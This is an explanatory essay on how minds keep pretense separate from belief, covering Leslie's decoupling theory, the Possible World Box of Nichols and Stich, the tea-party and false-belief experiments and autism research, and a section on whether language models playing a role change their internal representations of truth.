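# How the mind keeps pretense apart from belief, and whether language models do the same

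## Why pretending does not confuse the pretender

Pretense is acting or thinking as if something were so while knowing that it is not. A child who holds a banana to her ear and says hello is pretending that it is a telephone. Most children begin to play this way between about 18 and 24 months of age. Adults pretend in games and on stage, and many philosophers and psychologists suspect that people use the same abilities to follow a novel, plan for an event that may never happen, or work out what someone else is thinking.

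A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone still sees the banana correctly and knows what it is. Yet she must also represent it, somewhere in her mind, as a telephone, since otherwise she would have no reason to talk into it. It is puzzling that this false representation of the very object she is looking at doesn't lead her to believe that some bananas are telephones, or make her unsure what a telephone is. Writers on the subject use the term "quarantine" for keeping pretended content from entering or corrupting what the pretender believes.

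Much of the modern debate goes back to Leslie (1987), *Pretense and Representation*. Alan Leslie, then a psychologist at the Medical Research Council's Cognitive Development Unit in London, found it puzzling that children begin pretending in their second year, before their knowledge of the world is secure. Evolution should favor minds that represent the world as accurately as they can, and pretending deliberately distorts reality while the child is still building the system that holds that knowledge. Leslie proposed that the mind copies an ordinary representation into a marked context, where the copy no longer has its usual implications about the world. In 2000, the philosophers Nichols and Stich proposed instead, in *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, that the mind has a separate workspace for pretense, the Possible World Box. Others doubt that pretense needs any special mental state. Choosing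 among these answers requires a clear idea of what counts as pretending.

### Pretending, being mistaken and playing with toys

People often act as if something were so without pretending. Someone who leaps up from a table because he mistakenly thinks he has seen a spider is not pretending that one is there. Young children can be wrong in many more ways. A child may take a lump of wood for soap, be unable to tell shells from cups, or never have learned that pillows and cushions differ. If she acts on one of these errors, for example by drinking from a shell she takes for a cup, she is not pretending. A pretender perceives the actual situation correctly, a condition the psychologist McCune-Nicolich called "double knowledge". Leslie added that the pretender must be using this knowledge during the act. A child who can usually tell a shell from a cup but fails to on one occasion is making a mistake,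 so she is not pretending.

Lillard (2001), in *Pretend Play as Twin Earth*, says that pretending requires a pretender, some piece of reality, and a mental representation that usually differs from that reality. The pretender must project the representation onto the reality knowingly and on purpose. In her example, a child pretends that a box is a boat. If the child rows the box without thinking of it as a boat, perhaps to show somebody how rowing works, she is only acting as if it were one. A psychotherapy patient who sees his mother in his therapist may be well aware that he is doing so, but he is not pretending, because he does not do it intentionally. Lillard does not list action as a requirement. The child may leave her boat at the pretend shore and lie down twenty feet away to pretend to sleep, but the box is still a boat in her game, and she may protest if somebody tries to take it.

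It is harder to tell whether a child is pretending when she plays with toys. An infant may set out a toy tea set in the usual way, or push a toy car along the floor while making engine noises. Leslie, following the psychologists Huttenlocher and Higgins, suspected that this may not be pretense. Adults see a replica of a car, but the infant may see an ordinary object whose customary use includes making the noise. Smiles or knowing looks do not settle the matter. Huttenlocher and Higgins were prepared to trust only speech in which the child reveals the pretense before she acts, and Leslie pointed out that a determined skeptic could attribute even that to a learned routine. Because the same behavior can come from different internal states, a watertight definition of pretense in terms of behavior is extremely hard to write.

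Leslie therefore counted play as pretense only where there is reason to think the child has done at least one of three things in her mind: let one object stand for another (a shell is a cat), given an object a property it lacks (a doll's clean face is dirty), or invented an object that is not there (a spoon). This definition is strict and may leave out some real pretending with realistic toys, but it separates pretense from behavior that only looks like pretense from outside. The spider's victim and the infant with the toy car are both in earnest, and only an observer would describe them as acting "as if" something were true. The child with the banana is acting "as if" from her own point of view too.

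### Beliefs, desires and boxes

The claim that the child does not *believe* that the banana is a telephone requires some account of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011, substantially revised January 2026) describes two main ways philosophers separate belief from imagination. The first appeals to the norm that belief aims at truth. A liar who does not regard it as true that his pants are on fire cannot believe that they are, though he can imagine it. The philosopher Neil Sinhababu has objected that this norm is neither sufficient nor necessary for telling the two apart. The second appeals to what each state does. If the liar believes that his pants are on fire, he will pour water on himself, but if he only imagines it, he typically will not.

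Nichols and Stich start from the functional approach, which a theory of mental mechanisms can use most directly. They adopt a picture they describe as common ground in cognitive science and philosophy, in which the mind contains two quite different kinds of state, beliefs and desires. Perception causes some beliefs directly, and inference derives others from beliefs a person already has. Bodily monitoring systems produce desires such as thirst and hunger, and practical reasoning combines desires with beliefs to produce further, instrumental desires. For example, a thirsty person who believes that there is juice in the refrigerator comes to want to open the refrigerator. Practical reasoning also settles which goals to pursue at a given moment and passes the decision to the systems that control movement.

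Cognitive scientists often draw these roles as boxes joined by arrows. In these diagrams, believing that Socrates was an Athenian means having a representation with that content in one's "Belief Box", and wanting sunshine tomorrow means having a representation of a sunny tomorrow in one's "Desire Box". The same content could be in either box, but it would play an entirely different role in each. Nichols and Stich warn against reading the diagrams as maps of the brain. "Belief Box" is shorthand for all the mental states that play the causal role of belief. Those states share an important cluster of causal properties that other states lack, but they need not be next to each other in the head, and they can differ from one another in significant ways.

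During the game, the content *this banana is a telephone* is active in the child's mind and guides what she does with her hands and voice. If it played the full role of a belief, it would combine with her desires in the ordinary way, and she would try to call her father on a banana when she badly wanted to speak to him. A theory of pretense has to explain where the mind keeps such content, or what stops it from having the usual effects of a belief, and how it can still produce the game.

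### How well the separation holds

Nichols and Stich had ten college students act out scenes in a laboratory room, including eating in a fancy restaurant, talking on the telephone with a banana as the receiver, and being a dead cat. Afterwards they asked those who had played the restaurant scenes whether it had ever seemed to them that they were really in a restaurant, and all of them said no. The exercise was informal and relied on self-reports, and Nichols and Stich claimed no more for it. Still, the result is what anyone would expect. The child, likewise, does not end up believing that he really talked to Daddy.

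Pretending does affect the pretender's real beliefs and emotions. Pretenders remember accurately what they pretended, so they acquire true beliefs about the game. Nichols and Stich cite an experiment by Gopnik and Slaughter (1991) in which three- and four-year-olds easily recalled their past pretenses, but most of the three-year-olds could not report false beliefs they had held earlier. If pretending were a sort of brief false belief, children should find the two equally hard to recall. Pretending can also cause real emotions. In a recorded play session that Nichols and Stich reproduce, a boy aged four years and nine months refuses to pretend that a monster is coming, saying it is too scary.

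Quarantine therefore comes in degrees. The philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler, who gave the term its standard definition in *On the relation between pretense and belief* (2003), wrote that pretense is quarantined *to the extent that* events in a pretend episode have effects only within that episode. For example, a child who "spills" pretend tea does not expect the table to be wet. Quarantine can also fail, which is called contagion. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person who imagines a scary monster in a closet then hesitates to open the closet door, though she need not believe in the monster. An adequate theory has to allow for the hesitation and the accurate memory while explaining why beliefs about closets and bananas do not change.

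### What quarantine protects

Leslie began with what he called primary representations, which are mental representations that describe the world literally, as perception and ordinary knowledge do. He then asked what would happen if a child had only these to pretend with, and he identified two kinds of damage that would result.

Pretending could confuse a child by changing what her concepts mean. Suppose that her mental symbol CUP gets its meaning from links to the sight of cups, which let her tell cups from shells. On the simplest account, when she pretends that a shell is a cup, her mind forms a new link between CUP and the sight of the shell. If that link has the same status as the old ones, CUP now covers shells too. Every further game would stretch some symbol in the same way, so her concepts would grow vaguer the more she played, when they should be growing more precise. Paradoxically,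 a child for whom the shell has really become a cup can no longer *pretend* that it is one. Leslie called this corruption of concepts "representational abuse".

Pretending about properties would do similar harm. A child who pretended that a red car was yellow would stretch the meaning of "yellow". If she pretended that an empty cup contained water, "empty" would now apply to cups with water in them, and she could no longer infer from *the cup is empty* that the cup contains nothing. If she pretended that a wholly imaginary object was present, there would be nothing in view for a symbol to link to. Leslie used this argument against earlier accounts. Jean Piaget had described a girl's pretense that her mother's hair was a cat as a "symbolic identification", and McCune-Nicolich had written of a child's internal definition of a stick as a horse. Leslie granted that neither meant this literally,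 but thought they had left the real relation between the two representations unexplained.

The argument concerns an imaginary, badly designed mind, and it works only if the pretend link and the ordinary link have equal status. Anyone who objects that the mind labels the pretend link differently has already accepted some form of quarantine, though which form remains an open question.

The second kind of damage would be to the child's knowledge of the world, when somebody else does the pretending. Infants learn what telephones are partly by watching people talk into them. An infant who sees her mother talking to a banana, and who doesn't understand pretense, can only store the scene in the same literal way. Leslie remarked that she would end up with "some funny ideas about either bananas or mother or both". Children of 18 months can already share pretend games with older siblings, so they must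 have some way to mark what they learn from a game as different from what they learn outside it. Representing who is pretending, and what they are pretending, would help them even more.

Leslie took the parallel between the two dangers as a hint that one mechanism deals with both, and hence that pretending and understanding pretense in others are a single ability. Nichols and Stich prefer to keep solitary and shared pretense apart. A recent experiment with an ape bears slightly on this question. In *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, Bastos and Krupenye reported in 2026 that Kanzi, who had learned to communicate with printed symbols, could correctly identify where pretend "juice" was after a human pretended to pour it between containers. In Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*, the Harvard psychologist Paul Harris, who was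 not involved in the study, cautioned that Kanzi had followed a pretense set up by humans, whereas two-year-olds routinely produce their own. Perhaps an animal can follow a pretense without being able to invent one, but a single ape cannot show that, and not having seen Kanzi invent a game is weak evidence that he could not.

### The same question about a language model

A language model is a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Asked about astronomy, it will say that the Earth orbits the Sun; asked to play Aristotle, it will say that the Sun orbits the Earth. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) investigated whether the role changes only the model's output or also what the model represents internally as true. They use "belief" as shorthand for measurements of the model's internal states, together with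 tests of whether it stands by a claim when challenged and reasons from it. They do not claim that a model literally holds beliefs. As with the toy car, different internal states could produce the same behavior, in this case the model's denial that the Earth moves.

False content could affect a language model through its weights or its context. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model is in use, and they store the model's general knowledge. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how they can connect the Golden Gate Bridge with San Francisco, so that a mention of one brings up the other. The context is the text the model is currently processing, including any instruction to play a part. An instruction to play Aristotle changes only the context, so it cannot overwrite stored knowledge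 in the way Leslie feared for the infant watching her mother. Further training on Aristotle's opinions does change the weights, so it could have a lasting effect. How an instruction alone affects the model's processing while the role lasts is still an open question.

That processing runs through a design called the transformer. The model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes lists of numbers called activations for each one. Each successive layer of the model adds to these activations along a pathway called the residual stream. Some of the additions come from the weights, as when the name of the bridge brings up its city. Others come from attention, a mechanism that compares the current token with earlier ones and copies information from those that match best. Because of attention, the model reads "bank" as a riverbank when "water", "mud" and "fish"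 appear nearby, and an instruction at the top of a conversation can alter how it processes every word that follows. By the time a model playing Aristotle reaches the word "Earth", the stream can contain both what training put into the weights and what the role has brought in from the context. Researchers look for the difference with a truth probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones using only the model's activations. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that such a probe may pick up something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. Its reading can also change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that a model can come to represent statements as non-factual by the end of a conversation that it represented as factual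 at the start.

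## 1987 to 1994: Leslie's decoupled copies

A child's pretend games could corrupt her concepts, a danger Leslie called representational abuse. This danger rules out the simplest design for a pretending mind, in which the child links two ordinary, literal representations, *this is a banana* and *this is a telephone*. As literal descriptions of the same object, they contradict each other, so the child would have to give one up. Links between single concepts also carry too little information. A child who pretends to wash a doll's dirty face with a clean cloth uses the same concepts as one who pretends to wash a clean face with a dirty cloth, so the mind must represent whole propositions to tell the two games apart.

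A separate mental code for pretense would avoid the contradiction, but it would keep the child from using what she knows in the game. She lifts the banana to her ear and talks to it because people do that with real telephones. Leslie wanted her concept of a telephone to be the same in the game as in her general knowledge. He therefore needed a way to use an ordinary concept without its ordinary consequences, and he modeled it on sentences about mental states.

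### Three kinds of pretense and the logic of "believes"

Philosophers had long known that some ordinary inferences fail after a verb such as "believes". When Leslie was writing, Margaret Thatcher was the prime minister of Britain, so if the prime minister lived at No. 10 Downing Street, Mrs. Thatcher lived there. Yet a child who didn't know that Mrs. Thatcher was the prime minister could believe that the prime minister lived there without believing that Mrs. Thatcher did. The philosopher W. V. Quine called this "referential opacity". Inferences about truth and existence also fail after such verbs. "John believes the cat is white" does not entail that the cat is white, or that it isn't. "The king of France is bald" presupposes that France has a king, but "Jacqueline believes the king of France is bald" does not.

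Each of these oddities matches one of the three kinds of pretense in Leslie's definition.

| Kind of pretense | Example | What the pretense suspends | Matching feature of "believes that ..." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object substitution | This banana is a telephone | Reference: the concept normally picks out telephones | Swapping two names for one thing can make a true sentence false |
| Pretend property | The doll's clean face is dirty | Truth | The embedded proposition may be true or false |
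| Imaginary object | There is a spoon here | Existence | The thing mentioned may not exist |

Leslie explained this by proposing that a single form of internal representation underlies both pretense and our understanding of mental states, and that both inherit its properties. In *Pretending and believing* (1994), he added that a single mechanism would explain why there are exactly three basic kinds of pretense, and why children begin all three together instead of in stages.

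The match is weaker evidence than it looks. A false description of a scene must be wrong about what a thing is, what it is like, or whether it is there at all. A mind that kept false descriptions in a separate workspace, as Nichols and Stich later proposed, would therefore produce the same three kinds of pretense without representing any mental state. We would also expect the three kinds to appear together if any single mechanism produced them.

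### A copy in quotation marks

Leslie proposed that when a child pretends, her mind copies a primary representation, such as *this is a banana*, into a marked context, a step he called decoupling. The marking works like quotation marks, which let a reporter print John's remark "The king of France is bald" without claiming that France has a king. The original representation keeps its normal role, so the child still knows that she is holding a piece of fruit. She can change the copy to "this banana is a telephone", which would be nonsense as a literal description.

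Because the copy represents another representation and not the world directly, Leslie called the result a metarepresentation, a term he borrowed from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Pretense therefore has a different structure from error. A child who mistakes a shell for a cup has only an inaccurate primary representation, whereas a child pretending the shell is a cup has to treat her own representation as a representation.

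Leslie's comparison with quotation faced a known objection. The logician Rudolf Carnap had analyzed belief sentences as relations to quoted sentences, and Alonzo Church had shown that the analysis fails because it depends on the wording of particular languages. Leslie followed the philosopher Jerry Fodor in replying that the objection doesn't apply if what is quoted is an expression in the mind's own code and not a sentence of English or German. The reply assumes that the mind has such a code, which not every psychologist accepts.

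The theory adds only two items to that code. One is the decoupling marks. The other is PRETEND, which stands for a relation between an agent and some decoupled content. Leslie wrote it in capitals to distinguish it from the English word, and gave it three places:

PRETEND(*a*, "*e*₁", *e*₂)

Here *a* is the agent, "*e*₁" is the decoupled expression, and *e*₂ is a primary representation of some part of the actual situation. When a child watches her mother talk into a banana, *a* is her mother, "*e*₁" is the content about a telephone, and *e*₂ is the child's primary representation of the banana. She can store the whole structure as a fact about her mother without storing anything false about bananas. When the child plays alone, she is the agent.

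Leslie kept PRETEND separate from the decoupling marks because some relations between agents and information require the information to be true and the things it mentions to exist. If you saw the king of France yesterday, for example, there must be a king of France. SEE and KNOW therefore take no decoupling marks, but PRETEND and BELIEVE do. Leslie suggested that this difference could help children learn what the corresponding verbs mean.

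The relation has a third place, *e*₂, because a child pretends that *this* banana is a telephone, not that bananas in general are or that the one across the room is. Decoupling cuts an expression's direct connection with the world, so something must reconnect it with a particular object. Leslie called this anchoring, and tentatively suggested that the mind anchors a pretend expression to whichever part of the current perception matches it best.

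### An empty cup of tea, step by step

Leslie called the mechanism that does this the decoupler and divided it into an expression raiser, a manipulator and an interpreter. The rest of his model consists of perception, which supplies representations of the present scene, and the central systems, which hold those representations along with memory, general knowledge and action planning.

Suppose a child sees an empty cup on a table. Perception sends *the cup is empty* to the central systems. The expression raiser puts a copy of this representation inside decoupling marks and leaves the original unchanged. The manipulator then retrieves from memory that cups can contain tea and builds the pretend representation I PRETEND "this empty cup, it contains tea". The interpreter anchors this representation to the actual cup. It can also pass the representation back to the central systems, which may store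 it.

Now the child turns the cup over. She has a general rule that liquid pours out of an upturned container, and another that liquid wets whatever it lands on. Some earlier researchers had thought that children must learn a separate set of such rules for play. Leslie replaced the separate set with the principle that the output of an inference has the same status, primary or decoupled, as its input. The interpreter fetches the ordinary rule about upturned containers, and the manipulator applies it inside the quotation marks to get "tea pours out of it". Another cycle gives "this table is wet". Both conclusions stay inside the quotation marks, so the child still believes that the table is dry.

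The child really turns the cup over, although the tea is imaginary. In Leslie's model, UPTURN is both part of the inference rule and a command to the systems that control movement. As long as the command stays outside the quotation marks, the body carries it out. This is Leslie's account of how quarantined content can still produce a game, but it covers only actions that the child performs for real. It does not explain why she lifts an empty cup toward her lips and usually stops short. In *Pretense and Representation Revisited*, Leslie (2002) suggested that in such cases the mind also decouples the representation of the goal, and noted that researchers had hardly studied the relation between pretense and action.

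Pretend games can also start from memory. A child who remembers her birthday party may raise that memory, add the knowledge that parties have cakes, and infer "there is a birthday cake at my party" even though she sees no cake or anything like one. The interpreter then has nothing to anchor the cake to, so she may search the room for a prop. If she recalls a pretense from an earlier day, such as "teddy is ill", the teddy may be missing. Leslie thought this difficulty might explain why children sometimes refuse the substitute toys that experimenters offer.

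The three components are a proposal about what functions the mind must perform, and no evidence in 1987 showed that it performs them in three separate steps. Within three years, one of them, the expression raiser, had lost much of its purpose. The original notation placed the banana inside the quotation marks, although the banana is the real object that the pretense is about. Leslie and Frith (1990), in *Prospects for a Cognitive Neuropsychology of Autism*, moved it outside, and in 1994 Leslie wrote the structure as mother PRETENDS (of) the banana (that) "it is a telephone". In this version, only the false description is decoupled. The mind can assemble that description from memory without first copying the scene, which was the expression raiser's job.

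The new notation also makes it easier to see how inference works. *The empty cup is full* is a contradiction, but *I pretend the empty cup is full* is not. *I pretend the cup is both empty and full* sounds wrong again, so the word "pretend" doesn't simply switch off the detection of contradictions. Leslie and Frith explain this by proposing that decoupling creates an extra level, and that the mind draws inferences at one level at a time. In *I pretend the empty cup "it is full"*, emptiness belongs to the upper level and fullness to the lower, so the mind doesn't combine them. In *I pretend the cup is both empty and full*, both belong to the lower level, so they contradict each other. On their account, a restriction on which representations may combine protects the child's beliefs, and the rules of reasoning stay the same.

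### The tea party

If ordinary causal rules work inside pretense, young children should be able to work out what follows from an imaginary event even when the objects in front of them show no sign of it. Leslie tested this with ten children aged 26 to 36 months (average 32.6), after leaving out two others who would not cooperate or did not pay attention. An experimenter played with each child using toy animals and told a story in which Sammy Seal's friends were coming to his birthday party. The game contained five hidden tests.

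In the first, the child "filled" two toy cups from a bottle, and the experimenter turned one of them upside down, shook it and put it back. The child then had to point to the full cup and the empty cup, though both were empty throughout. In another, Sammy upturned a "full" cup over Porky Pig's head, and the experimenter asked what had happened to Porky. Larry Lamb later rolled over a bare patch of table that the experimenter had called a muddy puddle. Larry then needed a bath, so the experimenter pretended to undress him, put the imaginary clothes down in one spot, and bathed him in a hollow between four toy bricks. The experimenter then scooped a cup through the hollow and asked the child what was in it. Finally, the child had to reach for the imaginary clothes and dress Larry again.

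All ten children picked the right cups, which would happen by guessing about once in a thousand times. Nine of ten identified the bath water, and all nine who were asked to dress Larry went to the correct place on the table. When asked about Porky, children either said he had got wet or reached for a tissue to wipe him. No child drew a wrong conclusion, and the only failures came from two children who said they did not know or gave no answer.

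The results support the claim that two-year-olds apply what they know about liquids and mud to imaginary liquids and mud, and that they keep track of where in the room the imaginary things are. They do not show that children can do this as soon as they begin to pretend, since even the youngest participant, at 26 months, had probably been pretending for some time. They also do not favor Leslie's decoupler theory over other theories in which pretense draws on ordinary knowledge. The psychologists Paul Harris and Robert Kavanaugh replicated and extended the study and, as Leslie acknowledged, interpreted it in line with the rival view that people understand others by simulating them.

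The child who pointed to the upturned cup as the empty one was pretending that an empty cup was empty, and another child pretended to refill such a cup, so a pretense can be true. Leslie later used this to argue that pretending that something is so cannot be the same as pretending to *believe* it. Pretend actions are fakes, so if pretending that the cup is empty meant faking a belief, nobody who really believed the cup was empty could do it. But the children pretended the cup was empty while believing that it was.

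### Pretense as an early theory of mind

In psychology, "theory of mind" is the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others and to predict behavior from them. Because Leslie's formula includes the agent, a child can use the same structure to pretend and to recognize that her mother is pretending. He concluded that pretense is an early form of theory of mind, and that the decoupler is part of its innate basis. By 1994 he had made the decoupler part of a specialized "theory of mind mechanism", which represents agents in relation to information as other systems represent objects in space.

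Leslie's main evidence is that solitary pretense and the recognition of pretense in others appear at about the same age. He pointed out that an infant can have beliefs long before she can think about anybody's beliefs, because having a belief requires only that the mind process a representation in a certain way. But he saw no similar period in which children pretend but cannot recognize pretending. He inferred that the human ability to pretend consists in using the concept PRETEND. He conceded that nature could have built pretenders in some other way, and he doubted that two-year-olds know that pretending is a mental state. Researchers went on to dispute whether a pretender needs the concept at all.

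Leslie's theory has to explain why children who can represent a mother's pretense at two usually cannot understand a false belief until about four. In the standard test, Sally hides a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. When asked where Sally will look, most four-year-olds correctly say the basket, but younger children tend to point to the box. Leslie first attributed the delay to the amount of reasoning required. A mother makes the content of her pretense obvious by exaggerating her gestures or announcing "This is a telephone!" Nobody announces a false belief, so the child has to work out what Sally saw, infer what she now believes, and predict her action from that. He also suspected that three-year-olds do not yet understand that immaterial things such as thoughts have concrete causes and effects.

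He supported this with an experiment in which three-year-olds saw that a familiar candy box held a pencil. Most could report that they had thought it held candy, yet nearly half predicted that a friend would expect a pencil. This suggests that they can represent a false belief but struggle to work out how one arises. However, the three-year-olds in Gopnik and Slaughter's later study usually failed to recall their earlier false beliefs, so the evidence is less secure than it seemed in 1987.

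In 1994 Leslie gave a more specific account, developed with Daniel Roth and Laila Thaiss. Beliefs are supposed to be true, so the child assumes by default that Sally's belief is true. To answer correctly, the child must suppress this assumption and pick out the earlier location from memory. A general "selection processor", which matures slowly, does both. Asking "Where will Sally look for her marble *first*?" should help by suggesting that the search may fail and drawing attention to the first location. In an experiment by Luca Surian and Leslie, 83% of three-year-olds passed with this wording. To check that they were not just pointing to the first hiding place, the researchers ran a version in which Sally watched the marble move, and 88% correctly chose the new location. This is good evidence that three-year-olds have some concept of belief that the standard test hides. It does not show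 what two-year-olds understand, and Josef Perner, among others, still held that children come to a new understanding of belief at about four.

### The autism prediction

If one mechanism serves both pretense and belief, damage to it should impair both. Leslie noted that autistic children produced little pretend play for their mental age, while children with Down's syndrome pretended as much as expected for theirs. The theory therefore predicted that autistic children, even those with high general ability, would have particular trouble with false beliefs, and that children with Down's syndrome would not.

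Simon Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Uta Frith had tested this in 1985 with the Sally and Anne story. The autistic children had a higher average IQ than the children with Down's syndrome (82 against 64), but only 20% of them passed, compared with 86% of the children with Down's syndrome and 85% of typically developing children aged about four and a half. All the autistic children answered the control questions about the marble correctly. In a second study, the same researchers asked children to put pictures into order. The autistic children did very well with stories about physical causes but performed at chance when the story depended on what a character believed. Both studies came out before the 1987 paper, which presented them as tests of its reasoning, so they count as support but not as successful predictions.

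The result held up in further tests. Leslie and Frith reported that when people acted out the story instead of dolls, 28% of autistic children passed, against 100% of children with specific language impairments and the same verbal mental age. On the candy-box test the figures were 17% and 92%. Deborah Zaitchik had replaced Sally's outdated belief with an outdated Polaroid photograph, so that the problem kept its structure but no longer involved anyone's beliefs. Typical three-year-olds fail both versions. Autistic children, Leslie reported, pass the photograph version but fail the belief version, so the general difficulty of the problem cannot explain their failure. Asking autistic children where Sally would look "first" did not help, and only 28% passed.

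Leslie and Frith revised the theory in response to other findings. Between 17% and 28% of the autistic children in these studies passed, and retests gave the same results, which is hard to reconcile with a decoupler that does not work at all. Baron-Cohen then gave ten autistic participants who could pass the Sally and Anne test a harder test, about one person's false belief about another's belief. None passed, compared with six of ten participants with Down's syndrome. Leslie and Frith took the overall pattern to be a severe delay, with a further impairment in many children. They dropped the original suggestion that the fault lies in the expression raiser, and claimed more broadly that autistic children are impaired in forming and processing metarepresentations. They left open whether the fault affects the decoupled content, the concepts of mental relations, or the inferences that children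 draw from them.

The broader claim is easier to defend but harder to test. By 1994 the prediction about false belief had held as a difference between groups but not for every autistic child, and it could not show which part of the mechanism was at fault. The psychologist Peter Hobson also offered a rival explanation, that autism begins with a disturbance of emotional contact. Leslie and Frith replied that the autistic children had ordered pictures of everyday social interactions as well as typical four-year-olds did. That reply is only partly convincing, because the autistic children had substantially higher mental ages.

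In 2002 Leslie wrote that pretense requires decoupling, but so does false-belief reasoning, and probably other hypothetical thinking. If so, a general failure of decoupling should impair reasoning about suppositions of every kind. A deficit limited to reasoning about minds would have to lie in the concepts PRETEND and BELIEVE, or in the machinery that uses them.

### Information with limits on its use

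Leslie referred his readers to the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby for the wider role of decoupling. *Consider the Source* (Cosmides and Tooby, 2000) starts from the observation that humans depend far more than other animals on information that is true only locally or for a time. !Kung San hunters, for example, tip their arrows with a poison from one local species of beetle, which is toxic only as a larva. Applying such knowledge outside its limits is dangerous, and inference makes the mistake worse, because each false premise leads to more false conclusions. Cosmides and Tooby call this the scope problem.

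They argue that the simplest kind of mind treats whatever information it has as reality, so it has no need to label anything as true. It just replaces old information with new. They call information "architecturally true" when the mind lets it move freely and combine with anything else it can interact with. Only information of limited validity needs a tag, such as *in autumn*, *Clifford claims that* or *it is false that*, and the mind may not use that information without its tag.

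Supposition works the same way. Othello can suppose that Desdemona was unfaithful with Cassio, and infer that Cassio has betrayed him. The inference is sound within the supposition, but if the conclusion were not restricted to it, he would believe it without evidence. Cosmides and Tooby also specify when the restriction can be lifted, which Leslie's rule for pretense did not. Evidence that the supposition is true lifts it from everything that follows from the supposition. Action can also lift it, by making the supposition true. A hunter chasing a monkey in a tree may suppose that the branch to the next tree were broken, and conclude that the monkey could not escape. Once he breaks the branch, he can act on that conclusion.

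Leslie's structure is then one member of a large family. Its agent is a tag for the source of the information, and PRETEND specifies the agent's relation to that information. Cosmides and Tooby add a tag for time, which distinguishes *Nike believes it* from *Nike used to believe it*. They regard pretense as a limiting case of the ability to act on information that may not be true, which people use constantly, as when someone walks home as if a leopard were hiding in the shadows. Plans and goals also need tags, because otherwise the mind would record an intended action as one already performed.

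Most of this is an argument about what a mind like ours would need, and there is little evidence that the brain solves the problem with tags. Cosmides and Tooby cite an experiment by Richard Gerrig and Deborah Prentice, whose participants read a story containing claims such as "Most forms of mental illness are contagious". Afterwards they judged statements that conflicted with general knowledge faster than statements that agreed with it. Cosmides and Tooby take this as a sign that the mind stores the two kinds of statement separately. But people may simply be quick to reject an obvious falsehood, wherever they store it.

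Maintaining tags takes resources, so Cosmides and Tooby expect the mind to drop a tag once it has enough corroboration or trusts the source. Most people know that apples are edible, for example, but cannot remember who told them. Quarantine might fail if the mind drops a tag too soon, because in this design the mind treats untagged content as true. People who cannot remember whether they locked the door or only meant to may have lost a tag in this way.

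## 2000: a separate workspace for pretense

Quotation marks and source tags are labels that stop pretended content from acting like knowledge, so a mind can keep both in the same store. Nichols and Stich instead proposed a separate store, the Possible World Box, and described the processes that fill it and draw on it. They thought earlier theories left out so much of this machinery that nobody could tell how those theories would explain a particular pretend game. They admitted that their own account includes a good deal of guesswork, but argued that evidence can refute a detailed theory and its makers can then repair it.

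### What ten students did

Philosophers usually invent their examples of pretense, but Nichols and Stich worried that invented examples would leave out something a theory should explain. They took some examples from published records of children's play and collected others by filming ten students acting out scenes and interviewing them afterwards. Six students played alone, pretending for example to be a train, to bake a cake, or to be home at night and hear a suspicious noise in the basement. Eight, including four of those six, played in pairs as staff and customers in a fast-food restaurant and a fancy one. Nichols and Stich found five things that a complete theory should explain.

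Every pretend game starts from a premise, such as that one player is a diner and the other a waiter. A player has to invent the premise or work out what somebody else has in mind. Players can also refuse a premise, like the boy who found the pretend monster too scary.

Players then draw inferences. In one fast-food scene, the student playing the cashier asked $4.85 for an imaginary order, took $20 in play money and handed back the correct change, $15.15.

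Players also add things that nothing in the game implies. One diner turned down the wine list, as she said she would in real life, because she didn't like the risk of having to prove her age. She also said she was allergic to pepper, which she had made up. A waiter whose customer wanted a sharper knife brought an imaginary two-handed Japanese sword, then swung round and beheaded the customer's imaginary companion. He later told the researchers that he would never be so careless with a real sword.

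Most obviously, players act out what they pretend. A student pretending to be a dead cat held her arms up stiffly, as if rigor mortis had set in. A theory of pretense has to explain why she acted at all, and how she knew to lie stiff when playing a dead cat and move jerkily when playing a train.

The last feature is quarantine, meaning that the students kept the pretend restaurant apart from reality. Those who had talked into the banana also said they had never seen a telephone made out of a real banana.

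The study supplied examples and did not test the theory. Some students were interviewed with their partner in the room, and all knew a camera was running. Nichols and Stich also built their theory to fit these five features, so the fit is not independent evidence for it.

### Filling the workspace

Like the Belief Box and the Desire Box, the Possible World Box holds representations, but these describe what the world would be like if certain assumptions held, whether or not the person believes those assumptions or wants them to be true. The mind builds each description for the occasion and stores it only temporarily. Nichols and Stich use "possible" loosely, since the box can hold the assumption that there is a greatest prime number, which is mathematically impossible. They suspected that the workspace evolved for planning, hypothetical reasoning or understanding other minds, and that pretense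 makes use of it. The philosopher Gregory Currie had suggested that imagination evolved for trying out courses of action. Nichols and Stich found this too narrow, because people also use imagination to work out, say, what heavy rain would do to their house.

A game begins when the mind places a premise in the workspace, for example *this [banana] is a telephone*. Little follows from the premise alone. To know that she should hold one end to her ear, the child needs her knowledge of telephones, which is in her Belief Box. Nichols and Stich first try letting all her beliefs into the workspace along with the premise. This brings in what she knows about telephones, but also her beliefs that the thing in her hand is a banana and that nobody can talk through it. An inference mechanism that used all of these would produce contradictions everywhere.

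Nichols and Stich solved the problem with a mechanism that people also need outside pretense. Nichols believes that his baby is asleep in her crib with her teddy bear beside her, until he hears the bear hit the floor, followed by giggling. He has to drop several beliefs and keep all the others. When Stich walked into his doctor's office and learned that President Kennedy had been killed, he had to change many beliefs at once. Nichols and Stich call the mechanism that makes such changes the UpDater, and they think it is probably part of the inference mechanism. In pretense, the UpDater handles the premise as it would handle news. It goes through the beliefs that have entered the workspace and removes or alters those that conflict with the premise. It does this only in the workspace, so the child still believes that she is holding a banana. Equivalently, the UpDater can filter out conflicting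 beliefs before they enter. In a footnote, Nichols and Stich also consider a variant in which only beliefs relevant to the premise get in.

The same inference mechanism that produces real beliefs then works on what the filter has let through. Nichols and Stich suggested that it can do this because pretense representations and beliefs share the same code, a hypothesis that researchers later tried to test.

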